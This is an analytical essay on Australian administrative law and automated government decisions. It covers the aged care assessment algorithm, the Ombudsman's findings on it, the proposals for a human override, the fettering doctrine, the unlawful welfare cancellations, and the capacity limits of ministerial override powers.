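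Some doubt remains, mainly because of the third layer. The tribunal has to follow the Rules but does not have to follow the assessment manual, which is only departmental policy. If the equations are in neither the Act nor the Rules, an applicant could argue that they don't bind the tribunal, and that it should judge for itself how her troubles combine. The department could reply that the Rules adopt the tool's method as a whole. Its staff consulted the team that handles reviews while drafting the guidance, but the released emails don't show what they concluded.

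### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began his investigation in April 2026. He was examining complaints about the assessment system, not the algorithm itself, a distinction that critics found close to absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the commissioners for human rights and age discrimination supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

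In his 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also wrote that the department may still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created". The three accounts of who sets a funding level support his view.

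Anderson criticised the department for publicly citing trials and consultations in support of the tool when these concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he found that the department had held no meaningful consultations on the current model.

The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts that many welfare recipients did not owe. In the first, the commission called for a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to business rules and algorithms. In the second, it called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. An official was commenting on the recommendation about public access when they argued, in the email of 19 October 2025, that independent experts could examine the algorithm. The department therefore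 knew about the issue before the Act began.

The report also criticises the department's supervision of the assessors. The department did not ensure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults in the system.

The finding about qualifications complicates Anderson's main recommendation, a law that would let humans replace the tool's result on clinical grounds. If nobody has checked that every assessor is clinically qualified, some of the people given this power might not be. The department would have to check first, or give the override only to people whose qualifications it had confirmed. Press accounts also differ on who would hold the override. EconoTimes names assessment delegates, while UA.News and SocialMag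 name assessors. The delegate reviews the assessor's finished work and may never have met the older person, so a law would have to specify which of them can override the tool.

Anderson made ten recommendations. Besides the change in the law, he called for a comprehensive review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. He thought the weaknesses he had found justified an independent clinical evaluation. He also wanted stronger audits and clearer explanations of how to seek review.

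Anderson did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy. According to Orange City Life, he said many outcomes were inappropriate, but an investigation of complaints can't show how common they are, because people who are content with their level have no reason to complain. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These don't show how common errors are either. The system completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 alone, so 150 examples could come from a tool that is nearly always right or from one that is often wrong.

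In its reply, the department pointed to its trials and the 200,000 assessments. It has also defended standardised assessment, citing consistency and limited funds. It "noted" the recommendation to change the law, without committing to act on it, and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

Consistency is worth having, but a tool can be consistent and still wrong, as it would be if it underrated everybody with dementia by one level. The limit on funds doesn't clearly favour strict levels either. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) names the IAT among several features of the program that too often speed up people's decline and their move into residential care or hospital. If the Inspector-General is right, the government will spend some of what it saves on home support on residential and hospital care instead.

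### Who would hold the override next

The opposition responded with the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which reached Parliament in June, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The Greens and Senator Pocock co-sponsored the bill, which would let qualified assessors override the IAT if they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) presents this as protecting assessors' discretion to make professional decisions about care.

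On that description, an assessor could use the override only to raise a person's level, for example by moving the woman from level 3 to level 4. This protects older people from a sceptical assessor, but it also means that overrides could only add to the cost of the program and that assessors could not correct levels the tool set too high.

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only Labor voting against it, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, and Aged Care Insite reports that the party later moved to shut down debate on the bill there.

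Rae claimed that the bill would cost 6 to 11 billion dollars and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated, and the cost also looks doubtful. Moving someone up one level adds at most about 20,000 dollars a year, so assessors would have to move at least 300,000 people up a level to add 6 billion dollars in a single year. Only about 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026. If Rae meant the four years that a federal budget usually covers, the number falls to 75,000, or almost one in five of those people.

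Even that lower number is hard to reconcile with Rae's other claim, that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a small number of people. He could answer that assessors would raise levels out of sympathy, whether or not the tool was wrong. That worry is reasonable, and it was part of the government's case for removing the override. But it supports limiting the grounds for an override, or auditing how assessors use it, at least as much as it supports reserving the override to the System Governor.

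On the day of the Senate vote, Rae announced the government's own plan to send cases with "extenuating circumstances" to the System Governor. Under the plan, the delegate could only refer a case, and the assessor would have no role in the override. According to SocialMag, the government announced the new review route on 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, and Anderson welcomed it but asked for more structural changes. EconoTimes reports that the route is expected to start in January 2027.

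The System Governor can already replace a level that is "not correct". The plan adds a regular way to bring cases to the System Governor and somewhat wider grounds for replacing a level. How much this helps depends on whether the new law frees the System Governor from the criteria in rule 81-10. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the plan but told Brown that several details still needed work, including how people could appeal. Senator Anne Ruston, who championed the opposition's bill, objected that the government was offering a mechanism that might appear in a few months when the Senate had already passed a law.

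The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The review does not allow anyone to override a result. It will probably finish after the escalation route opens, so the department will have to staff that route without knowing how many results are wrong.

The Senate committee's interim report on Support at Home, published in November 2026, made 19 recommendations, one of which was a human override. According to HeadTopics, clinicians would be able to override decisions on both funding and priority. If the committee means "clinicians" strictly, assessors without clinical training would not get the power. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, is a Greens senator whose party co-sponsored the bill, so the recommendation is unsurprising. To become law, it would need the support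 of the House, where Labor has so far blocked the bill.

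## Does the law expect discretion to be exercised in the first decision?

The Australian government's plan for aged care lets a program decide first and brings in a human afterwards. Whether that sequence is lawful depends on the kind of power the program uses. An official who is given discretion by statute must consider the individual case before deciding it. But if the statute fixes one result for each set of facts, a program can apply the rule because there is nothing to weigh.

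### A policy may guide the decision but not replace it

An official who has a discretion but follows a fixed rule instead of using it "fetters" the discretion, which makes the decision unlawful. For this principle, Sales cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a House of Lords judgment reported in 1971. Britain's Board of Trade, the original defendant, could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but it had a policy of refusing them for any item costing less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than 4 million pounds on gas cylinders that cost just under 20 pounds each.

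The company lost. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as the department will still listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials had considered British Oxygen's arguments before they refused. The principle therefore entitles an applicant to a decision-maker who can hear an unexpected argument and is free to act on it, but not to a different result. A program can apply the 25-pound policy perfectly, but it can't respond to an argument that its form has no field for.

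The leading Australian case is *Green v Daniels* (1977). Karen Green left school in Tasmania at the end of 1976 and claimed unemployment benefit. Officials refused because their policy treated school leavers as ineligible until the summer holidays ended. Under the Act, eligibility depended on whether she was unemployed, was willing to work and had taken reasonable steps to find a job. Justice Stephen, sitting alone in the High Court, held that the department could not replace those criteria with a fixed date. He did not award her the benefit, because the department still had to decide her claim properly.

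Green's case extends the principle beyond statutes that say an official "may" do something. The Act gave her a right to the benefit if she met the criteria, but somebody had to judge whether her steps to find work were reasonable. A fixed rule can displace that kind of judgement as easily as it can displace an open choice.

Miller explains the principle by Parliament's purpose in granting a discretion. Parliament gives up some control over individual outcomes because it accepts that no rule can settle them in advance. An agency would defeat that purpose if it then wrote the rigid rule that Parliament had chosen not to write. Miller concludes that, in practice, agencies can't fully automate discretionary decisions.

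Official guidance has mostly taken the same view. The barrister Hogan-Doran, in *Computer says “no”*, traces this view to a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body. The federal government's 2007 guide to automation adopted the council's 27 principles and assumed that people would keep making the discretionary decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's March 2025 guide is more tentative. It says the courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies not to automate a discretion without independent legal advice.

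### Can there be a decision if nobody made up their mind?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, described as including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a template and did not read the letter the computer produced before it was sent.

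Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had never concluded that the office should forgive the interest, so the letter did not bind the tax office.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with agencies' use of computers to make decisions, and that agencies would undermine administrative law if they could disown what they had sent out as a decision. His concern is practical, since Pintarich, like anyone else who receives an official letter, had no way of knowing what the officer had been thinking.

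Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that a program acting alone never makes a decision, so there would be nothing for the woman on level 3 to appeal or for the System Governor to override. The judgment can be read more narrowly, because the tax office had not set up its template to decide about interest. But it shows why an agency that wants to automate needs a deeming provision.

Several Australian statutes allow computer programs to make decisions on an official's behalf. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister use programs for any purpose for which the minister "may, or must" make a decision, and treats the results as the minister's own. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 and section 582 of the Aged Care Act work in a similar way. Hogan-Doran recounts that Justice Melissa Perry found it difficult to say whether the programmer,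 the policy-maker, the authorised official or the computer makes the decision in such cases.

A deeming provision names an office-holder as the decision-maker, but it does not establish that anyone considered the case. Suppose a statute requires the minister to take an applicant's health into account, but the program collects no health information. If the program refuses the application, the refusal counts as the minister's decision, and a court can set it aside because the minister did not consider the applicant's health. The words "may, or must" appear to let a program use discretionary powers too, so a government could argue that Parliament has already authorised automated discretion. The counter-argument is that this permission does not extend to leaving the discretion unused.

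### How an Australian welfare system went on cancelling payments

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss the appointments, job searches and other tasks they must complete to receive benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, imposes the financial penalties. The framework's software follows programmed business rules.

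Contracted employment agencies record a demerit for each task that a person misses without a valid reason. After three demerits, the agency interviews the person about whether the tasks are appropriate. After five, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements, and anyone it finds capable enters the "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment is cancelled, and the person has to reapply and wait four weeks for payments to resume.

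Before each of these penalties, a Services Australia officer considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded a third failure without one, the system cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 this matched the law, because section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required the Secretary of DEWR to impose the penalty.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum said that officials could now decide against cancelling a payment if the penalty would have no practical effect or was otherwise not the appropriate response. It gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The officer therefore also had to decide whether a person without a reasonable excuse should lose the payment.

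The system continued to cancel payments as soon as an officer recorded the failure. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), neither the officers nor the program considered whether to cancel. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. The deeming provision in section 6A made them the Secretary's decisions, but it did not make them lawful without that consideration.

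In every one of these cases, a human officer judged the excuse and the computer turned that judgement into a cancellation. An agency can truthfully say that a person is involved in its process even when nobody exercises the discretion, because the person is deciding a different question from the one that calls for discretion.

The 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people, some more than once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) notes that 46 per cent of them were First Nations people, who made up 16 per cent of those using the contracted employment services. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or a recent traumatic relationship breakdown. A person deciding whether to cancel might have thought such circumstances relevant.

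### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR intended the new wording to support existing practice, not change it, and told Services Australia so while the bill was being drafted in April 2021. Services Australia had asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR repeated that it expected no changes to processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

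Inside DEWR, the policy staff assumed the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. They later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

DEWR's reading has some support. The explanatory memorandum also said that the government did not expect processes to change, and courts sometimes use these memoranda to interpret a law. But the same memorandum described a broad flexibility to decide against a penalty, and the text of the section was plain. No court has ruled on the cancellations. That they were unlawful is the Ombudsman's opinion, although DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted all his recommendations.

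The quality checks missed the fault because they compared decisions with the agencies' understanding of the law, and both agencies believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. As a safeguard, the 2022 amending Act required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering matters including natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, she had not made one. DEWR had put its draft aside after the Robodebt royal commission to wait for a common government approach to automated decisions.

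### How the fault came to light

In September 2023, external lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the lawyers' warning.

Some delay is understandable, since stopping a penalty that Parliament created is a serious step and the first warning was not a settled opinion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted this and was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September. By March, he thought, it knew enough to act, and by continuing it passed the risk of being wrong to the people who would lose their payments. The pause did not cover a neighbouring section, under which another 45 people then received automated cancellations before DEWR paused that section too on 24 September.

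DEWR did not publicly announce the pause in July. It mentioned the pause in statistics published in November 2024, shortly after its staff briefed the Ombudsman, and the Secretary explained it to a Senate committee in February 2025. That same month, Services Australia wrote to a person in the penalty zone, warning that the next failure could lead to cancellation.

The problem extended beyond the 964. In March 2025, DEWR also paused penalties for "unemployment failures" because those decisions might also be invalid. DEWR has identified 8,659 of them since April 2022.

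Some penalties have since returned. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) says that they returned on 26 October 2026 and that agencies had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under these rules. Most of these cancellations must have been separate from the 985, and probably affected people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks. Brookes's *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026) reports that DEWR said it was putting in place the necessary IT changes, better guidance and training. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) claims that the restored powers still allow cancellation without human oversight.

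If that claim is right, it seems inconsistent with the government's spending. The Point (2026) reported that a mid-year budget update set aside $44 million for the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers who would consider people's individual circumstances.

### The remedy for the 964

DEWR reviewed every cancellation in two stages. In the first, its staff read the records that existed at the time. *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains that DEWR repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in those records. If the records were incomplete or suggested that cancellation had been appropriate, DEWR wrote to the person and asked for more information, such as whether they had been ill, lacked transport or stable housing, or experienced family violence.

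By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefits.

DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this neither fair nor reasonable. He replied that the actual cancellation was unlawful and had immediate consequences, even if a lawful one had been possible. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The first letters did not tell people when the cancellation had happened or why.

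### Can a later override cure the first decision?

Supporters of automation can argue that none of this would matter if someone could correct the decision afterwards. In a large system, most first decisions would be the same whether or not a human considered them, so it would be cheaper to let the program make them all and have people review only the few that applicants dispute. On this view, an applicant who eventually gets full and fair consideration has received everything the law owes her.

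The courts have partly accepted this argument in cases about unfair hearings. In *Twist v Randwick Municipal Council* (1976), a Sydney council ordered a man to demolish his house without first hearing from him. The High Court of Australia held that the council did not have to hear from him, because he could have appealed to a court that would have considered the whole matter afresh. In *Calvin v Carr* (1979), the Privy Council (then a final court of appeal for New South Wales) held that a full rehearing by a racing club's committee had cured any unfairness in the stewards' decision to disqualify a horse's part-owner.

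Other judges have been less willing to treat an appeal as a cure. In *Leary v National Union of Vehicle Builders* (1970), an English case about a man expelled from his trade union, Justice Megarry asked why someone entitled to both a fair trial and an appeal should have to settle for an unfair trial and a fair appeal. In *Calvin*, the Privy Council rejected this as a general rule but did not adopt the opposite rule. The result depends on the scheme, how serious the first defect was, and whether the process as a whole was fair. The Privy Council also gave weight to racing club members' acceptance of the club's procedures when they join, whereas somebody who needs unemployment benefits has made no comparable choice.

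These cases concern unfair hearings rather than fettered discretion, so they apply only by analogy, but they suggest two features to look for in a later correction. The appeals in *Twist* and *Calvin* were available as of right, and the body hearing them could decide the whole matter again. Merits review in aged care has both features, within the limits of the rules that bind the reviewer. The System Governor's override has neither, since requests for it can go unanswered and it covers only results that are "not correct". A person who depends on the override may therefore never be heard, although the principle against fettering gives her a right to be.

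A later correction also cannot undo what happened in the meantime. In 2025 the benefit for a job seeker was usually between 715 and 837 dollars a fortnight, while a research estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at 978. People already below that line lost four weeks' income when they needed it for rent, and some waited more than three years to get it back.

In aged care, a backdated correction may help even less. If the System Governor moves the woman to level 4 after several months and backdates the change to the original decision, she gains funding for a period that has passed. She can't use it to buy the help with showering she went without.

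Correcting a decision later also moves work from the agency to the applicant. The agency should have asked about her circumstances before it decided. Instead, she has to find out that something went wrong and prove it. In DEWR's second stage, for example, about 310 people had to supply more information to have any prospect of payment, assuming each of the 651 recommendations concerned one person. Only 54 had done so by December 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to add, but after three years, many would have struggled to remember why they had missed a particular appointment, let alone document it.

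The Commonwealth Ombudsman made a related point about payment suspensions, which can begin automatically as soon as somebody in the penalty zone misses a task. He recommended that agencies ideally allow the person five days to get back in touch or give a reason before the money stops. Correction after the program has acted works best under this arrangement, because a human considers the explanation before any harm is done. But a result that has no effect until then is close to a draft.

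DEWR's approach to compensation has better support in law than the Ombudsman's criticism might suggest. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that practically ruled out release. The prisoners received only nominal damages, because the Home Office would have detained them anyway under a lawful policy.

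That reasoning works only if someone can reliably reconstruct what a lawful decision-maker would have done. The Home Office case concerned prisoners who would inevitably have been detained lawfully. In the welfare cases, nobody had asked the relevant questions at the time, so the records were least informative about the circumstances that mattered. Sales notes that courts strongly resist justifications that public bodies produce after the event, and the department that made the mistake is not a neutral judge of whether it mattered. Compensating the remaining 310 or so people at the average amount already paid would have cost about 450,000 dollars, far less than the 44 million for fixing the system.

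### If the law leaves no choice, there is nothing to fetter

The strongest objection to applying this to aged care is that the fettering principle protects only discretions that a legislature has granted. In the welfare system, for example, the law on 7 April 2022 required a penalty once the officer had rejected the person's excuse, so the software could lawfully impose it. The next day, the same software produced an unlawful result because one word in the statute had changed.

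A legislature can have good reasons to choose "must". Fixed criteria let people know what to expect and stop officials from favouring applicants who are articulate or remind them of their own parents. Fixed criteria also make clear who is responsible. If a rule treats people with dementia badly, voters can blame the minister who made it, and Parliament can disallow it. When a harsh result comes from thousands of separate judgements, it is harder to find anyone to blame.

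On this argument, the woman whose 36 points produce level 3 cannot complain that anyone fettered a discretion, because if rule 81-10 fixes the criteria completely, no assessor, delegate or program has a discretion to depart from them. Her objection is to the rule itself. A new override on broader grounds would create a discretion where the law had provided none. The first decision would still be lawful, so the override would have no earlier defect to cure.

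This seems right as a statement of the law, and it answers part of the criticism of the aged care system. A first decision made without discretion is not unlawful just because a human would have been kinder. The law expects officials to use a discretion at the stage the statute sets, which need not be the first.

The argument has two limits. The first is that the criteria must come from somebody with the power to set them. Karen Green won because the department made the rule about school leavers, while the Act called for a judgement about her individually. Her case would help an aged care applicant only if the equations in the Integrated Assessment Tool's third layer fall outside the Aged Care Rules, and whether they do is still unsettled.

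The other limit is that criteria can look fixed and still require judgement. Before 2022, the welfare law used the word "must", but the duty arose only after an official had considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. No list of acceptable excuses could have replaced that step. Similarly, if a statute makes a payment compulsory for anyone whose home is "unsafe", somebody has to decide what is unsafe before the result follows automatically. A program that reduces that question to a few tick-boxes may have narrowed the law.

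The objection also implies that if the government gives the System Governor a power to act in "extenuating circumstances", the fettering principle will apply to that power because it is a discretion. The department could write a policy about which circumstances usually count. But it could not instruct staff, or program a computer, to reject every request based on dementia, because it would have to leave room for unusual cases.

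### When a statute automates the discretion itself

Parliament can go further and let the program exercise the discretion, as proposed section 59B would for the disability scheme. This would remove much of the fettering objection, because the rule against fettering rests on what Parliament is presumed to want when it grants a discretion, and Parliament can displace that presumption with sufficiently clear words. Nobody had programmed the Targeted Compliance Framework to weigh a person's circumstances, so that case leaves open whether a program that did weigh them could lawfully make the decision.

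It is less clear what it means for a program to exercise discretion. If the software applies fixed rules, someone in the agency has to decide in advance which facts count and how much. This creates a policy that nobody can depart from in an individual case, which *British Oxygen* ruled out. Unlike the Aged Care Rules, such a policy might never come before Parliament. A law of this kind could therefore allow a policy that is as rigid as a rule but receives less scrutiny.

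A machine-learning system finds its own patterns in past cases, and it may not be possible to say which facts led to a result. Sales sees this as conflicting with administrative law, which requires officials to use a power only for its proper purpose and, in some cases, to give reasons. A system trained on officials' past decisions would also tend to repeat what they usually did, but discretion matters most in unusual cases.

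The agency could reduce both problems by programming the system to send unfamiliar cases to a person, but it would have to specify in advance what makes a case unfamiliar. A rule that refers everyone with both dementia and poor balance would cover the woman on level 3, but it would miss someone endangered by a violent relative if the form does not ask about relatives.

The courts would still have a role, but the grounds of challenge would change. Hogan-Doran points out that automation can reduce or even eliminate the risk of bad faith and improper purpose, which depend on what a decision-maker was thinking. That is a benefit, but it also leaves an applicant with fewer ways to challenge the result. She could still argue that the program answered the wrong question or left out something relevant, but to prove it she might need the code and an expert to explain it. Sales expects that courts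 will have to allow more expert evidence and perhaps cross-examination of experts, which are normally avoided in judicial review and would make it slower and more expensive.

Most people who receive a funding decision will not bring such a case. For them, the first human to consider their circumstances would be whoever handles an override or a review. If the law also reserved the override to senior officials, a small group would hold nearly all the human discretion in the scheme, and they would see only the cases that reached them.

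## What happens when only a few people may intervene?

Ministers and heads of departments hold many legal powers that they rarely use in person, because the law usually lets their staff act for them. When a legislature reserves an override for these officials, staff can do less on their behalf. The officials must then find time for every request or let staff choose which ones to pass on, which may leave staff deciding the cases that the legislature reserved.

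### How officials act in a minister's name

Under the Carltona principle, staff can act for an office-holder who cannot do everything in person, without formal delegation. The principle comes from a case about a food company whose factory the British government took over during the Second World War. The company complained that an official rather than a minister had considered the matter, but the Court of Appeal held that the official's consideration was enough.

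David Illingworth explains in his 2020 essay *Medieval institutions and god-like technology* that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego". The decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The principle covers even serious decisions. In *Oladehinde v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1990), the House of Lords allowed immigration inspectors to order deportations on the Home Secretary's behalf, but expected the official to be suitably senior and to be someone for whom the Home Secretary accepted responsibility. Illingworth doubts that a minister could pass a decision to a machine on those terms without first ensuring that it decided fairly and for reasons people could explain.

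A statute can displace the principle expressly, by providing that only the minister may use a power, or by implication, when a court infers from the wording and context that Parliament wanted the minister to decide personally. The department knows about an express restriction in advance, but it may discover an implied one only after officials have spent years assuming they could use the power themselves.

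### An invalid order in Northern Ireland

In July 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. A Minister of State signed the order, and the more senior Secretary of State had not considered the case personally, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Appellant) (Northern Ireland)*. Adams tried to escape and was convicted for it. Decades later, he learned from newly released government papers that there had been doubts at the time about whether his detention was lawful, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020).

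FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) sets out the two neighbouring paragraphs on which the outcome of Adams's case depended. The first allowed an order where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that somebody had been involved in terrorism. The second allowed a Secretary of State, a Minister of State or an Under Secretary to sign the order. In 2020 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Secretary of State had to make the decision, even if a junior minister could sign the document. Lord Kerr also thought that considering each case would not have been an impossible burden. Because the order was invalid, Adams had not been in lawful custody, and the court quashed his convictions.

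The order failed because the wrong person had made it, so the court did not need to decide whether the evidence against Adams was good. An override could fail for the same reason. Suppose a statute reserved the aged care override to senior executives, and a junior official moved the 84-year-old woman from level 3 to level 4. A court might hold that the official had no power to do so, and the woman could lose the funding even if level 4 was right for her.

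*Adams* also made it harder to tell which powers a minister must use in person. Lord Kerr suggested, without having to decide the point, that courts should not presume that officials may act for a minister, but should examine the legislation's framework, its wording and how serious the consequences are. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* warned that departments might have to rethink their general assumption that officials could do so. Illingworth expected cautious officials to send more decisions upwards, which would delay those decisions.

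Parliament later tried to undo the effect of *Adams* on other internees. The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 treated junior ministers as having always had the power to make these orders, and it barred compensation claims that relied on the ruling. In 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared those provisions incompatible with human rights law, but such a declaration does not repeal them. Illingworth had opposed retrospective validation when two other lawyers proposed it in 2020, because he thought decisions about fundamental rights needed the most careful consideration by those responsible to Parliament.

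### A minister who can replace a tribunal's decision

Under section 351 of Australia's Migration Act, only the immigration minister can replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant, if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Constitutional case*, people have called this power a "ministerial override" and a "provision of last resort". It corrects human decisions, not automated ones. Typically, an official has refused a visa and a tribunal has upheld the refusal before anybody asks the minister to intervene.

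The minister must use the power personally and has no duty to consider any request. AUSPUBLAW's *Limits on Non-Statutory Executive Power* notes that the section lists no factors for the minister to weigh. The minister can grant something the tribunal had no power to grant, but must give Parliament a statement of reasons for each intervention.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Ministerial intervention requests* (2022) and *Ministerial interventions made by Ministers* (2022), both answers to questions from a senator, show how often people asked ministers to intervene and how often ministers agreed. The figures combine section 351 with section 417, a similar power that Parliament repealed in October 2024.

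| Period | Requests | Interventions | Interventions per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 – June 2018 | 1,177 | 243 | 21 |
| July 2018 – June 2019 | 854 | 51 | 6 |
| July 2019 – June 2020 | 844 | 72 | 9 |
| July 2020 – June 2021 | 967 | 43 | 4 |
| July – December 2021 | 529 | 27 | 5 |

The last column is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, because some interventions probably concerned requests made in an earlier year. One request can also cover a family, and the 967 requests made in 2020–21 concerned 1,584 people.

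In 2020–21 the department also recorded 1,496 requests or referrals under two other personal powers, one of which lets the minister grant visas to people in immigration detention, bringing the year's total to 2,463. Spending an hour on each case would have taken the minister more than 53 hours a week over a 46-week year, on top of other duties.

Senator Paul Scarr's *Senate Speech*, a Senate hearing transcript he put online in February 2026, has newer figures. Between July and November 2025, officials referred 255 section 351 cases to a minister, and ministers intervened 157 times, though some of those interventions may have concerned earlier referrals. This success rate isn't comparable with the much lower one in the table, because the table counts every request and the 255 cases are only those that officials passed on.

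### Why the High Court stopped officials from closing cases

The High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023) concerned two people whose requests for the minister to intervene never reached a minister. Officials had been screening such requests under instructions that the minister issued in 2016.

Martin Davis, a British citizen, came to Australia in 1997 and stayed, mistakenly believing he had permanent residency. He discovered in 2014 that he had no current visa. After his application for a partner visa failed, he asked the minister to intervene. An Assistant Director in the department decided his case was not "unique or exceptional", and 88 days after his request the department told him it had closed the case. When he complained, the department treated the complaint as a second request and closed it within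 five days.

The other applicant, known as DCM20, was a Fijian citizen who had lived in Australia since the early 1990s. Ministers had personally turned down two requests from her, in 1997 and 2016. Officials closed her next two requests, the first after six days and the second after three weeks.

Six of the seven judges ruled for Davis and DCM20. Three of them said in a joint judgment that a minister's staff can normally analyse and summarise files, and that where a minister has no duty to consider requests, Parliament can usually expect staff to pick out those that deserve attention. But section 351 reserves the judgement about the public interest to the minister, and the three judges read this as covering decisions not to intervene as well as decisions to intervene.

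The instructions exceeded that limit. They gave examples of unique or exceptional circumstances, such as hardship to an Australian family or a law that worked unfairly in a particular case. The judges concluded that the test of unique or exceptional circumstances approximated the public interest. An official who closed a case for failing that test had made the minister's judgement, and nobody more senior would look at the case. The minister could not use general executive power to hand over a judgement that the Act forbade anyone else to make.

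The two applicants gained little in practice. The court declared that the officials had exceeded their power, but it did not grant anyone a visa or order the minister to read a request, and the minister remained free to ignore both applicants. It still matters who disregards a request, because a minister who refuses to look at requests has made that choice personally and can be asked about it in Parliament. In Davis's case, an Assistant Director judged whether his circumstances were exceptional.

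### How many cases can one official handle?

A calculation shows why departments screen. Suppose a program makes 200,000 decisions a year, close to the number of aged care assessments in 2024–25. The other figures are assumptions: 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, each correction takes an hour, and one senior official can spare four hours a week for 46 weeks of the year.

- Errors: 200,000 × 5% = 10,000 a year
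- Corrections: 4 hours × 46 weeks ÷ 1 hour = 184 a year

The official can correct fewer than 2 per cent of the errors. He or she could correct every error in the same time only if the program got fewer than one decision in a thousand wrong.

Most people who receive a wrong decision will not ask for a correction, so suppose only 1,000 requests arrive each year. The backlog then grows by 816 requests a year. A request that arrives at the end of the first year waits almost four and a half years behind 816 others. After five years the backlog is 4,080 requests, or 22 years of work for the official.

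Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that every request is justified. If half are not, and it takes an hour to find that out each time, the official can make only 92 corrections in the 184 hours.

The next table keeps the same assumptions, including that all requests are justified, and changes only the number of officials.

| Officials with four hours a week | Cases they can handle in a year | Share of the 10,000 errors | Effect of 1,000 requests a year |
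|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 1.8% | Backlog grows by 816 |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11% | No lasting backlog |
| 50 | 9,200 | 92% | Each official handles 20 requests a year |
| 55 | 10,120 | All | Each official handles about 18 requests a year |

With 50 delegates, the 1,000 requests would take about five weeks of their combined time. The department could use the remaining hours to look for errors that nobody had complained about, although these would be mixed in with the 190,000 correct decisions.

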